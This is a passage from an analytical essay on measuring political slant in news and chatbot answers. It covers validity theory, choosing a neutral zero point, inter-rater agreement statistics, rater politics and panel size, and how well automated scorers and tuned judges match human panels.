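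Much of the gap between the scorer and the raters in these figures is noise in the ratings. Each article's rating came from a single person, and a second person's ratings of the same articles, made with the outlet's name visible, correlated with the first person's at only about 0.39.

Some of the mismatch between the model's scores and the human ratings also comes from the difference between sharing and slant. Politicians share news about the places they represent. "Detroit" was among the words that most pushed the model's scores towards the Democrats, and "Texas" was among those that pushed them towards the Republicans. When Boxell and colleagues retrained the model on text without local place names, its accuracy at predicting the party fell to 79%. Its rank correlation with the human ratings also fell, from 0.31 to 0.28, so the place names had helped a little in predicting those ratings.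 Either place names are correlated with slant in real news, or they influence readers as well.

Scores based on legislators' language can agree even less with human judgement. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, tested a scorer trained on legislators' speeches and voting records. Its correlation was 0.85 on congressional speech but only 0.225 with three trained assistants' ratings of television news. Another phrase-based method reached 0.82 on the same television segments, so counting phrases can work, but congressional speech was a poor guide to how television presenters express slant.

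Audience politics is harder to use for checking the slant of chatbots than of news outlets. Groseclose and Milyo describe a 2004 study by the economist Daniel Sutter, who found that the three big American news magazines sold better in regions that voted more heavily for Bill Clinton and inferred that the magazines leaned left. A chatbot answer usually has one reader, so it has no audience to measure. A researcher could survey a chatbot's users as a group, but many of them may have chosen it for its price or coding ability.

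### A standard in writing

OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation checks answers against rules. Its judge penalises an answer for dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the political stance in the prompt, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering a contested question from one side, or refusing without good reason. Anyone who disagrees with a score can point to the rule and argue about it, which is harder to do with a panellist's rating of −14. The rules also stay the same when a party changes its platform.

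A score of zero on this scale means no bias under any of the five headings, and OpenAI has not observed one. Even the reference responses its staff wrote score above zero. Either the judge is stricter than the people who wrote the standard, or those people could not fully meet it. Checking the judge against these responses can show that it scores good answers lower than bad ones, but not that an unbiased answer would score zero.

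This affects how to read OpenAI's headline result, that its GPT-5 models cut bias scores by about 30%. A percentage reduction makes sense only if a score of zero means no bias. Suppose the reference responses, the best answers anyone has produced, average 0.05, and a new model lowers the score from 0.10 to 0.07. The score has fallen by 30%, but its distance above the reference average has fallen from 0.05 to 0.02, or by 60%.

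The scores don't show whether an answer leans left or right, but OpenAI gets some information about direction by comparing scores on liberal and conservative prompts. Emotionally charged liberal prompts reduced its models' objectivity more than charged conservative prompts did.

### Slant in the text and slant in the reader's eye

A panel reports how a text strikes its members, which may differ from how far the text itself favours one side. In April 2002 *The New York Times* covered a farm bill that included food vouchers for the elderly, and quoted an analyst from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities who called it "a terrific outcome". Readers may notice a slant if they know the centre as a liberal think tank, but those who have never heard of it see an expert. Groseclose and Milyo's method counts the citation whether or not readers recognise the centre.

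How slanted a text seems also depends on who reads it. Groseclose and Milyo cite the economist James Hamilton, who used surveys in which conservatives tended to see a liberal bias in the news and liberals a conservative one. Hamilton argued that people are more likely to notice bias the further the news is from their own position. If he is right, a panel's average rating depends partly on how far its members' views are from the text's, so replacing a moderate conservative with a committed one can change the result.

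Boxell and colleagues say they want to predict perceived slant, meaning how liberal or conservative a reader would think an article is. For that purpose, a panel is a small sample of the people whose opinion matters, and the main worry is whether it is large and varied enough. If slant is instead a feature of the text, the raters are trying to detect it, and they can all miss the same thing.

### Two views of validity

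Psychologists have a similar problem when they measure anxiety and intelligence. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to test scores when there is no accepted measure of the property to compare them with. Researchers set out a theory of how the property relates to other things, including some they can observe, and check whether the scores behave as the theory predicts. No single result is decisive. If a prediction fails, either the scores or the theory may be wrong.

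Slant scores have passed some tests of this sort. Rozado's two partisan models scored on the expected sides. His three other methods (a model judge, a measure of warmth towards politicians and a set of political quizzes) gave the same overall result as the phrase method, that chatbots lean left. But the quizzes put "base" models, which developers have not yet trained to hold conversations, near the centre, while the other methods put them slightly to the left. Rozado suspects that the base models' incoherent answers blurred the quiz results.

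Journalists who changed employers provide a better test. If the scores reflect slant, and editors influence slant, a journalist's scores should move towards those of the new outlet. They moved about 77% of the way. To test whether a change of subject explained this, Boxell and colleagues replaced each article's score with the average for its topic. With these averages, the shift almost disappeared, so a change of subject probably explains little of it. Removing place names from the training text hardly changed the 77%. The scores therefore seem to reflect something about how outlets write, even though they agree only weakly with any one reader.

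Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected Cronbach and Meehl's account in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). In their view, a test is valid for measuring a property if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because heat makes the liquid in it expand. Correlations can be evidence of such a cause, but they don't make a test valid. If a scorer rated answers further left whenever they contained the word "Detroit", its scores might correlate well with slant for years, but that part of each score would be caused by a place name rather than by slant.

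The causal view suggests testing the score directly by editing an answer. Adding a mention of the victims' families and the argument about deterrence to the answer that favoured abolishing the death penalty, with everything else unchanged, should move the score to the right. Then changing an incidental "Detroit" to "Dallas" should not affect the score.

The requirement that the property exists is harder to satisfy. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4o score television segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), and found that eight features of the language explained 73% of the variation in scores. In their formula, a segment with none of these features scores about 50. Supporting Democratic views lowers the score by 10.4 points, criticising Republican views lowers it by 8.2, and blaming Republicans lowers it by 9.1. A segment that supports Democratic views and criticises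 Republican ones therefore scores about 32, nearly the same as the score of about 33 for a segment that criticises Republican views and blames Republicans but doesn't support Democratic views.

Dutta and colleagues conclude that partisanship is a set of strategies rather than a single dimension. If so, a slant score is more like a cost-of-living index than a temperature. The prices in such an index are real, but someone has to decide how much weight to give bread and rent, and no experiment can show that the weights are correct. Support, criticism and omission are likewise real features of a text, which a scorer can detect well or badly, but a single score that combines them depends partly on how much someone decides each should count.

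Perceived slant meets Borsboom and colleagues' conditions more easily, because readers do react to texts and their reactions cause their ratings. A panel's average is then a valid measure of how its own members reacted, but it remains to be shown that other people would react the same way.

### Where is zero on tariffs?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the United States should raise tariffs. The answer includes four findings from economists' research that count against tariffs, one of which is that American buyers paid most of the cost of the 2018 tariffs. It gives one argument in favour, that a country may need to protect its steel industry in case of war. Suppose also that the answer summarises the research fairly.

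On a scale centred on legislators, the score depends on the year. An answer like this would have sounded Republican in 1993, when more House Republicans than Democrats voted for the North American Free Trade Agreement. It now sounds Democratic, because Republican leaders have defended tariffs under President Trump. The score depends on the latest polls if the scale is centred on the public, and it is zero if the scale is centred on the evidence.

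Groseclose and Milyo considered almost the same case, in which most of the facts favour free trade but liberals and moderates in Congress believe it does harm. An unbiased journalist, as the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer define one, would report more advantages than disadvantages because more exist. Groseclose and Milyo's own definition would have the journalist report more disadvantages, as Congress does. They call the difference semantic. They suggest that journalists should perhaps aim for the evidence-centred ideal first, but think it is nearly impossible to measure because nobody can list every fact that bears on a story.

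For a chatbot, the difference matters in practice because developers can train a model to improve its score. If speeches in Congress divide evenly over tariffs, a developer who wants a score of zero has to add three arguments for tariffs or drop three findings against them. Either change makes the answer a worse summary of the research.

Setting the zero point of a slant scale from evidence is practical only in narrow cases. Lott and Hassett compared newspapers' economic headlines with the official figures behind them. They found that nine of ten major papers were more likely to run a negative headline under a Republican president, after allowing for the state of the economy. They could make this comparison because the government publishes figures such as the growth rate, but there is no comparable official figure for whether the death penalty is just.

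### Is a convention enough?

One can also argue that no neutral centre exists. The midpoint between two parties is a political position, and a libertarian or a socialist may see a text that scores zero as taking sides against them. When the parties agree, a text that repeats their shared view also scores zero, even if it leaves out every dissenting argument. Someone also has to decide which questions are open to dispute, since few people want a chatbot to balance the arguments for and against slavery. OpenAI's rule on one-sided coverage applies only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and people who disagree about politics often disagree about which viewpoints are legitimate.

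This is a strong argument against any claim to have found the true centre, but a weaker one against measuring slant at all, because a stated convention is enough for many purposes. Mapmakers, for example, measure heights from sea level simply because it is convenient. Groseclose and Milyo say that their method can make only relative assessments, and point out that Boston is colder than Baltimore in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Gentzkow and Shapiro likewise say that their index compares newspapers with one another, not with a benchmark of "true" or "unbiased" reporting. The study of journalists who changed employers needed only differences between outlets, so the position of zero did not affect its result.

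A convention about where the centre lies therefore works for ranking chatbots or following one chatbot over time, provided that the testers choose it before they see the results. Otherwise they could pick the country or year that gives the verdict they want. A convention can also support a claim that a chatbot leans left of a specified centre, but it can't show that the chatbot is "neutral" without qualification, as the 2025 executive order puts it. An agency that wanted to enforce the order with a slant score would first have to choose a centre and write it into the contract.

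The comparison with temperature is limited, because Celsius and Fahrenheit put all cities in the same order, while different references for slant can put the same texts in different orders. A correlation of 0.225 between a scorer trained on Congress and human raters means that the two often disagree about which of two television segments is further to the left, and moving the zero point can't fix that. Similarly, Rozado acknowledges that he doesn't know how the chatbots in his combined ranking would rank under a different mixture of methods.

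## How far raters agree and how many are needed

Even if human judgement is an acceptable reference for slant, a panel of three can measure it poorly. Its members may disagree so widely that another three people would have given a different average. Agreement statistics can detect this problem, but they can't detect a blind spot that all three members share, which may lead them to agree closely.

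### Four measures of agreement

Suppose two raters score six chatbot answers on the Ad Fontes scale, and any score from −6 to +6 counts as neutral.

| Answer | Rater A | Rater B | A's label | B's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −14 | −10 | left | left |
| 2 | −8 | −2 | left | neutral |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | neutral | neutral |
| 4 | 0 | +2 | neutral | neutral |
| 5 | +2 | +2 | neutral | neutral |
| 6 | +4 | +8 | neutral | right |

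The raters give the same label to four answers out of six, so their percentage agreement is 67%. Some of those matches could be luck. Cohen's kappa allows for that:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Rater A calls two answers left and four neutral. Rater B calls one left, four neutral and one right. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would be expected to match on (2/6 × 1/6) + (4/6 × 4/6), or 50%, of the answers. Kappa is therefore (0.67 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.33.

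This form of kappa ignores how far apart two ratings are. Krippendorff's alpha can take the distance into account. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

For numerical scores, *D*ₒ is the average squared difference between two scores for the same answer, and *D*ₑ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the table. Here they are 12.7 and 78.7, so alpha is 0.84. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance. It also works with more than two raters and with missing scores.

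The intraclass correlation (ICC) divides the variation in scores into real differences between texts, each rater's general tendency to score further left or right, and leftover error.

ICC = *V*(texts) / [*V*(texts) + *V*(raters) + *V*(error)]

In the table these variances are about 38.4, 4.1 and 2.2, which gives an ICC of 0.86. The second variance arises because rater B scores three points further right than rater A on average. A version of the ICC that leaves it out measures only consistency and gives 0.95. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that consistency is enough for ranking faces by attractiveness, but picking out the faces above a fixed score requires absolute agreement. Saying that a chatbot leans left also requires absolute agreement.

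Different agreement statistics have given coefficients from 0.33 to 0.95 for the same twelve scores, so saying that raters "agreed well" means little without naming the statistic. The same effect occurs with real ratings. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a multilingual study of chatbots, reports a kappa of 0.44 for two raters of English passages, or 0.60 when near misses counted as partial agreement.

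### When most texts are neutral

Raters who can't recognise slant can still reach high percentage agreement if few of the texts are slanted. Budak, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Fair and Balanced?*, found that about 70% of news articles in *The New York Times* were neutral, 20% leaned left and 10% leaned right. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 54% of the articles (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). A rater who labelled every article neutral would agree with a careful colleague about 70% of the time.

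Budak and colleagues report 81% agreement between pairs of raters across all 15 outlets in their study. For a little over half of the same articles, Boxell and colleagues report a correlation of only about 0.39 between the two ratings, as mentioned earlier. A high percentage of agreement is easy to reach when most articles are neutral.

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), Zec, Soriani and colleagues had three evaluators classify 57 medical trials by whether they assigned treatments to individuals or to whole communities. The evaluators agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was 0.04 because almost every trial fell into the "individual" category. Zec and colleagues recommend another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.88 for the same ratings.

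The higher figure suggests that the evaluators agreed on the common category. But one of the three never used the "community" label, so the ratings contain almost no evidence that they could agree on which trials belonged there. A slant study with 95 neutral answers and five slanted ones would have the same problem. The researchers would need more slanted answers, because changing the coefficient wouldn't help. Forum AI adds extra examples of the rarer categories when it tests its experts.

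The choice of texts also affects the ICC. Ad Fontes reports a spread of about three points between analysts, which is an error variance of 9 if personal tendencies are ignored. If articles' true scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the reliability of one analyst is 144/(144 + 9), or 0.94. If the same analyst, with the same error variance, rates chatbot answers whose true scores have a standard deviation of three points, reliability falls to 9/(9 + 9), or 0.50. The three-point spread alone therefore doesn't show whether analysts can tell one text from another.

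### What more raters add

Averaging several people's scores cancels some of their individual errors. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of *k* raters from the reliability *r* of one:

*R* = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

The table applies it to a single-rater reliability of 0.60 and to 0.39, the correlation between the readers in Budak and colleagues' study.

| Number of raters | One rater's reliability is 0.60 | One rater's reliability is 0.39 |
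|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 13 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The second and third raters help a lot and later ones help less. Reaching 0.90 takes six raters in the first case and about 14 in the second.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the formula on a standard set of 353 word pairs, which 13 people had rated for similarity in meaning. One person's ratings had a reliability of 0.59, and the average of all 13 had a reliability of 0.95. Wong and Paritosh then collected 13 new ratings of every pair, twice. Single ratings from the two new sets agreed at 0.57, and the 13-person averages agreed at 0.94. They recommend publishing both the single-rater reliability, which describes the rating process, and the reliability of the average, which describes the data people use. A slant study that reports only the reliability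 of its average can hide low agreement between individual raters.

If individual raters' scores have a standard deviation of three points, the average of three raters has a standard error of 3/√3, or about 1.7 points. The 95% margin of error is roughly 3.4 points either way, so a panel average of −3 is compatible with no slant. An average of −13 is clearly left of zero, but it is also compatible with a true score of −11.

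Both calculations assume that raters' errors are independent. If each pair of raters has errors with a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the average becomes

SE = σ √{[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] / *k*}

With a three-point spread (σ = 3) and a correlation of 0.5, the average of three raters has a standard error of 2.4 points instead of 1.7. With a hundred raters, the standard error is still 2.1, because averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. Agreement statistics don't detect shared error. If all three raters miss the same omission, their scores will be closer together, and alpha and the ICC will usually rise.

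Another way to get more from raters is to ask them an easier question. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, cite a long line of psychological research finding that people compare two things more reliably than they place one thing on a scale. They showed crowdworkers pairs of arguments from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* and asked which was further left or right. A hundred arguments make 4,950 possible pairs, but 934 were enough to link all the arguments into one ranking. The method suits ranking chatbots, but it does not identify a neutral point, because every argument in a ranking could lean left.

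### Scores before and after discussion

Discussion makes raters' scores less independent. In the earlier example of an article about rent caps, the standard deviation of the three analysts' scores fell from 7.0 points to 3.6 after they talked, and the calculated standard error fell from 4.0 points to 2.1. The average now looks nearly twice as precise, even though no raters were added. Some of the change came from a good argument about the missing landlords, and some may have come from politeness or a wish to finish before a two-hour shift ended. The final scores don't show how much each cause contributed.

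There is still a good case for discussion. Otero and colleagues say that live sessions make analysts justify their scores and let one analyst point out what another has missed. This matters most for omissions. If only one of three people notices that an article quotes no landlords, two of the three private scores in the average will not account for the omission. In a discussion, that person can point it out and the others can check the article. Adding more raters might not help, since most of them might miss it too.

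A study can let raters discuss their scores and still show how far they agreed independently if it keeps the scores from both before and after discussion. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of computer-security research, did this when pairs of annotators classified the papers it covers. It reports their agreement before a third person settled the disputes (90%, with a kappa of 0.87). It also warns that the perfect kappa for entries written by consensus is not an independent estimate of reliability. Ad Fontes could easily publish agreement figures from before discussion too, since its analysts score each article alone before discussing it.

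### How raters' own politics affects the score

People who care strongly about a dispute tend to see neutral coverage of it as biased against their side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. Vallone, Ross and Lepper demonstrated it in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985) with television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. They showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of news and asked how it treated Israel, on a scale from 1 (strongly biased against) through 5 (fair) to 9 (strongly biased in favour). The average rating was 2.9 among the 68 pro-Israeli students, 6.7 among the 27 pro-Arab students, and 3.8 among the 49 neutral or undecided students.

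A panel with equal numbers from the three groups would have rated the coverage at about 4.5. The average of all 144 students is 3.9, because the pro-Israeli students outnumbered the pro-Arab ones. The panel's composition therefore changes the result by more than half a point on a nine-point scale, and Vallone and colleagues say they had no objective measure to show which figure was closer to the truth. Using only the neutral students wouldn't resolve this, because Vallone and colleagues suggest that these students may have been more pro-Israeli than they realised, as American public opinion generally was.

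The groups also disagreed about what the programmes contained. Pro-Arab students estimated that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable, while pro-Israeli students estimated 16%. Raters' politics may therefore affect the score even when their task is to count favourable references.

The effect does not always appear. Vallone and colleagues had earlier shown articles about the 1980 election to supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan and found no general tendency to see bias against their own side. Few of these supporters felt strongly about either candidate, and the election was already over.

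Budak and colleagues also found little sign that raters' own politics affected their ratings. They paid 749 people on a crowdsourcing website to rate 10,502 political articles from 2013. Two people rated each article, and only one of them could see which outlet had published it. Each rated how positive or negative the article was towards Democrats and towards Republicans, on separate five-point scales. The ratings did not correlate with the raters' own party and were similar whether or not the outlet's name was visible.

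The two studies probably differ because they used different raters and asked different questions. Vallone and colleagues recruited some of their students from pro-Israeli and pro-Arab associations and asked them whether the coverage was fair, which depends on what each side thinks the truth is. Budak and colleagues asked paid workers whether an article was kind to a party. That question is narrower and easier to answer without taking sides, but it misses some slant. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that an article can argue for a liberal or conservative position without favouring either party, so the chatbot answer that favoured abolishing the death penalty might score zero on both of their questions if it never mentioned a party.

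If raters' politics does affect their scores, equal numbers of left and right raters may not cancel the effect. Under the cut-offs that Ad Fontes published in 2021, an analyst could count as left-leaning with a self-assessment anywhere from −11 to −36. Suppose a panel has a left-leaning member at −30, a centrist at 0 and a right-leaning member at +15. Suppose also that each sees a text as further from their own side than it is, by a fifth of their own distance from the centre. They rate a text whose true slant is −10:

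- The left-leaning rater sees it six points too far right and gives −4.
- The centrist gives −10.
- The right-leaning rater sees it three points too far left and gives −13.

The average is −9, one point too far right, and the same offset affects every text this panel rates. The consistency version of the ICC would still be 1, because all three raters put the texts in the same order with the same gaps between them. The offset disappears if the left-leaning rater's position is −15 instead, so a balanced panel needs left- and right-leaning raters who are equally far from the centre.

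### Who should the three people be?

Even a well-matched panel of three has only one person from each political camp. On tariffs, a conservative who favours free trade and one who supports President Trump's policy may read the same answer in opposite ways, and a panel with only one conservative has to leave one of them out. Small panels also miss things that only some readers notice. If a quarter of readers would recognise a phrase as partisan, there is a 42% chance (0.75³) that nobody on a randomly chosen panel of three would recognise it. With ten people, the chance falls to about 6%.

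Some chatbot studies use raters recruited mainly for convenience. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) checked its scores against three unpaid volunteers from the researchers' own lab. The volunteers had not worked on the study, but people from one lab are likely to have similar educations and perhaps similar politics.

In *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*, Forum AI argues for using eminent experts as raters. It says that the median crowd worker can't judge whether an answer about nuclear negotiations with Iran gives the best version of each side's case. It also says that experts with public reputations are harder to pressure, and that insisting on "a perfectly balanced nose count" can get in the way of finding independent thinkers. The first argument is strong when slant comes from omission, because raters have to know about a point to notice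 that it is missing.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) reports how well pairs of Forum AI's experts agreed when they rated answers independently using written standards. Their alpha was 0.72 on whether an answer was neutral and 0.65 on which way the non-neutral answers leaned, just below the company's minimum of 0.67. The second figure is based on about 100 answers and has a 95% range of 0.51 to 0.78. These figures are respectable for a hard task, but they suggest that experts still disagree about slant.

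Goldfarb and colleagues support their use of experts with research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that expert intuition is reliable when people have had long practice with feedback in a regular environment. A doctor often learns whether a diagnosis was right, but someone who rates political slant can only learn whether other raters agreed, because there is no answer key. The research therefore supports expert judgements of factual accuracy better than expert judgements of slant. Knowledge may even increase the hostile media effect. In Vallone and colleagues' study, the partisans who said they knew most about the conflict saw the most bias against their side. But those students also felt most involved in it, so their feelings, rather than their knowledge, could have been the cause.

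Training should help analysts agree more often and teach them to look for omissions, but it also gives them shared habits, which can make their errors correlated. Ordinary readers lack this training and are cheap enough to recruit by the hundred, though their individual ratings are noisier.

The choice of raters depends on which kind of slant the score is meant to measure. A large, varied sample of ordinary readers is the obvious choice for perceived slant. For slant in the text itself, a few knowledgeable raters are more likely to find what an answer leaves out, provided they come from different political sides and someone checks their claims against the text.

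### Reporting disagreement as well as the average

Raters can produce the same average whether they agree or disagree. If three raters give an answer −5, −4 and −3, they agree that it leans slightly left. If they give it −16, −4 and +8, the average is still −4, but they disagree about which side it favours. A scorer trained only on averages learns to give both answers the same score.

Annotation researchers increasingly treat such disagreement as information. Budak and colleagues cite work by Barbara Plank, Dirk Hovy and Anders Søgaard, who found that people labelling language often disagree because a case is debatable, and who argued that researchers should embrace these disagreements rather than eliminate them. Goldfarb and colleagues partly accept this argument. Forum AI has a senior expert settle disputes, and sends the deepest ones to a larger group and, if necessary, a majority vote.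 Goldfarb and colleagues concede that a single final label hides ambiguity that may matter, and they plan to record that ambiguity in future. They also say it remains an open question whether another equally qualified panel would have produced different labels.

Averages are still useful, because ranking 20 chatbots from thousands of separate opinions requires combining them somehow, and much of the disagreement between raters is noise. Three ratings are also too few to show reliably how much people in general disagree over a particular text. If three raters' scores have a standard deviation of three points, and scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 1.6 to 19 points. A spread published for each answer would therefore mostly reflect chance.

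Disagreement is much easier to measure across a whole study. With 500 answers, researchers can publish the average score from left-leaning raters next to the average from right-leaning raters. If the averages are −5 and −7, both sides rate the chatbot as leaning left. If they are +3 and −15, the overall average is still −6, but the left-leaning raters on average rate the chatbot as leaning right. With only one or two raters on each side, that gap could reflect the individuals rather than their politics, so this comparison also needs several raters from each side.

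## How to tell whether a scorer matches its panel

Once a panel's average is steady enough to serve as a reference score, researchers can test whether the scorer reproduces it. They usually report a correlation, an average error or a percentage of matching labels. A scorer can do well on any one of these and still put a chatbot at the wrong point on the political scale.

### Three scorers and the same five texts

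Imagine that a panel and three different scorers rate the same five texts.

| | Panel | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | −12 | −16 | −7 | −6 |
| Text 2 | −6 | −10 | −11 | −3 |
| Text 3 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Text 4 | +6 | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| Text 5 | +12 | +8 | +17 | +6 |
| Correlation with panel | | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Mean absolute error | | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Average signed error | | −4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

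Scorer A rates every text four points further left than the panel does. Its correlation with the panel is still perfect, because correlation only measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. But the scorer gives an average of −4 to a set of texts that the panel rates as balanced on average.

Scorer B has the same mean absolute error, but its errors go in both directions and cancel out, so its average for the five texts is exactly right. However, it wrongly puts text 2 further left than text 1. Scorer B is therefore better for judging whether a chatbot leans left overall, and scorer A is better for judging which of two answers is further left. The mean absolute error doesn't show this difference because it ignores the direction of the errors.

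Scorer C gives every text half the panel's score. Trained models often compress scores this way, because guessing near the average keeps errors small when the wording gives few clues. Scorer C's average signed error is zero only because the test has as many right-leaning texts as left-leaning ones. If a chatbot gave only answers like texts 1 and 2, the panel's average would be −9 and scorer C's would be −4.5.

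Fitting a straight line to the scores reveals both problems:

panel score = *a* + *b* × scorer's score

A scorer with no offset or compression has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. For scorer A, *a* is 4 and *b* is 1, so adding four points to each score corrects it. For scorer C, *a* is 0 and *b* is 2, so doubling each score corrects it.

### Four points against three at Ad Fontes

Otero and colleagues compare their model's average error of about four points with the three-point standard deviation between analysts. The first figure measures how far the model is from a panel, while the second measures how much individual analysts differ, so they need some conversion before they can be compared. The estimates that follow are derived from these two rounded figures, and Ad Fontes has not published them.

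If the model's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, their average size is about 0.80 times their standard deviation (the exact factor is √(2/π)). A mean absolute error of 4 points then implies a standard deviation, or root-mean-square error, of 4/0.80 = 5 points.

The fair human comparison is a fourth analyst who scores an article that three others have already scored. The fourth analyst's score has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the average of the other three has a standard deviation of 3/√3, or about 1.7 points. If their errors are independent, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of √(3² + 1.7²), or about 3.5 points. The fourth analyst's average miss is 0.80 times that, or about 2.8 points. The model's average miss of 4 points is over 40% larger.

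Noise in the panels' averages explains little of the model's error. Without that noise, the root-mean-square error would fall only from 5 points to √(5² − 1.7²), or 4.7.

The estimate could make the model look worse than it is if the three-point spread comes from scores that analysts had revised after discussion. If their independent scores had a spread of 4.3 points, a fourth analyst would also miss by 4 points on average, so the model would be as close to the panel as a person is.

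Whether four points is a small error also depends on how the scores are used. If categories are 12 points wide and articles are spread evenly across them, an average error of 4 points puts about a third of articles in a different category from the panel's. The error should also be compared with that of a much cruder method. If an outlet's articles have a standard deviation of 5 points around the outlet's average, giving every article that average, without reading any of them, would also produce a mean absolute error of about 4. Ad Fontes uses its model on outlets it has already rated, so it could easily report this baseline.

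### A probe and three raters

*Clash of Languages* reports a human check of an embedding probe in enough detail to work through. Alfonso Amayuelas and colleagues had 11 language models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages supporting a position, such as favoring environmental policies, ten opposing it, and ten in response to a neutral request. They trained a probe to separate the supporting passages from the opposing ones, then used it to score each passage from a neutral request between −1 (opposing) and +1 (supporting). The scores measure support for a position, not left-right slant. The main finding was that the language of the request accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation in scores as the choice of model.

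The probes were trained only on passages that the models wrote on instruction, so agreement with human raters could not have come from tuning. Three raters filled in five forms, each with 98 neutral passages on the 14 topics. The passages were chosen at random without using the probe's scores, and the raters did not see those scores or know which model wrote each passage. They rated each one from −2 (clearly opposes the position) to +2 (clearly supports it), or skipped it if they couldn't tell.

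| Form | Correlation with probe, by passage | Correlation with probe, by topic average | Passages rated as opposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, first rater | 0.37 | 0.71 | 6 |
| English, second rater | 0.35 | 0.68 | 5 |
| Spanish | 0.31 | 0.70 | 6 |
| Greek | 0.34 | 0.51 | 8 |
| Russian | 0.36 | 0.77 | 9 |

The passage-level correlation is 0.34 when all the forms except the Russian one are pooled. The two English raters' scores correlated at 0.64 with each other, which the researchers treat as the human ceiling. They attribute most of the gap to "the difficulty of the graded judgment, not probe error".

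The arithmetic doesn't support that. When two raters' scores are compared, noise from both of them lowers the correlation. A perfect scorer would add no noise of its own, so its correlation with one rater could reach √0.64, or 0.80, which is higher than the so-called ceiling. Dividing the observed correlation by this maximum estimates how well the probe would match the raters if their ratings had no noise:

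0.34 / √0.64 ≈ 0.43

The raters' noise therefore accounts for the drop from 1.00 to 0.80, and the probe for the much larger drop from 0.80 to 0.34. The probe's correlation of 0.43 with the average of the two English raters supports the same conclusion. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that average has a reliability of about 0.78, so the corrected correlation is 0.43/√0.78, or 0.49. Squaring the two corrected correlations suggests that the probe captures between a fifth and a quarter of the variation the raters agree on.

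These estimates are rough, because the 0.64 comes only from English passages and the formula is meant for ordinary correlations, not the rank correlations used here. Some of the apparent probe error may also arise because the probe compares a neutral passage with the same model's arguments for and against a position, while the raters compared the passage with a short phrase naming the position. Whether the cause is probe error or this difference in comparison, anyone who reads a probe score as a reader's judgement of a text will be misled.

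Amayuelas and colleagues draw their conclusions from averages rather than scores for single passages. The topic-level correlations, 0.51 to 0.77, are much higher than those for single passages because averaging seven passages per topic cancels some of the noise. But with only 14 topics, these correlations are imprecise, and the 95% range for Greek runs from about zero to 0.82. Topics that lean the same way in every language would also raise the correlations, but the main finding is about topics whose lean differs between languages. Subtracting each topic's average across languages before comparing the probe with the raters would test that finding more directly.

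Averaging doesn't always improve a scorer's agreement with its panel. Forum AI has a separate judge for the quality of the sources that chatbots cite. Goldfarb and colleagues report that it ranked individual sources much as experts did, with a correlation of 0.76, but the correlation for the average source quality of whole answers was only 0.37. A validation study therefore needs to report agreement at the level where it draws its conclusions, whether that is single texts or averages.

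Another weakness is that raters labelled only five to nine passages on each form as opposing, as the last column of the table shows. A scorer that was poor at recognising opposition would therefore have only slightly lower correlations.

### Tuning a judge and then testing it

Forum AI tuned its judges to match its experts, continuing "until the alignment is robust", according to its post *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*. Goldfarb and colleagues explain that an AI coding agent suggests changes to a judge's instructions, aimed at the standards where the judge and the experts agree least. A person reviews each round, and the process stops when the judge's agreement with the experts stops improving or is about as high as the experts' agreement with each other.

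This is a sensible way to build a judge, but the final agreement figure from tuning will be too high. Consider 20 versions of a judge, each of which would agree with the experts on 80% of all possible answers. On a particular set of 100 answers, chance moves each version's result up or down by about four percentage points. If these chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically agree on about 87%. A developer who picks that version and reports 87% overstates its agreement by seven points. The versions of a real judge resemble one another, so the inflation is usually smaller, but the developer can measure it only by testing the chosen version on new answers. Those answers must stay unused until tuning is finished, because if the developer changes the judge after seeing the test result, the test set becomes part of the tuning.

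Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, Forum AI's white paper, report tests of this kind. They tuned the neutrality judge on about 300 pairs of prompts and answers and tested it on about 160 new ones. A second judge, which decides whether a non-neutral answer leans left, right or neither way, had about 200 pairs for tuning and 100 for testing. (Goldfarb and colleagues give smaller tuning sets, of about 100 and 60.)

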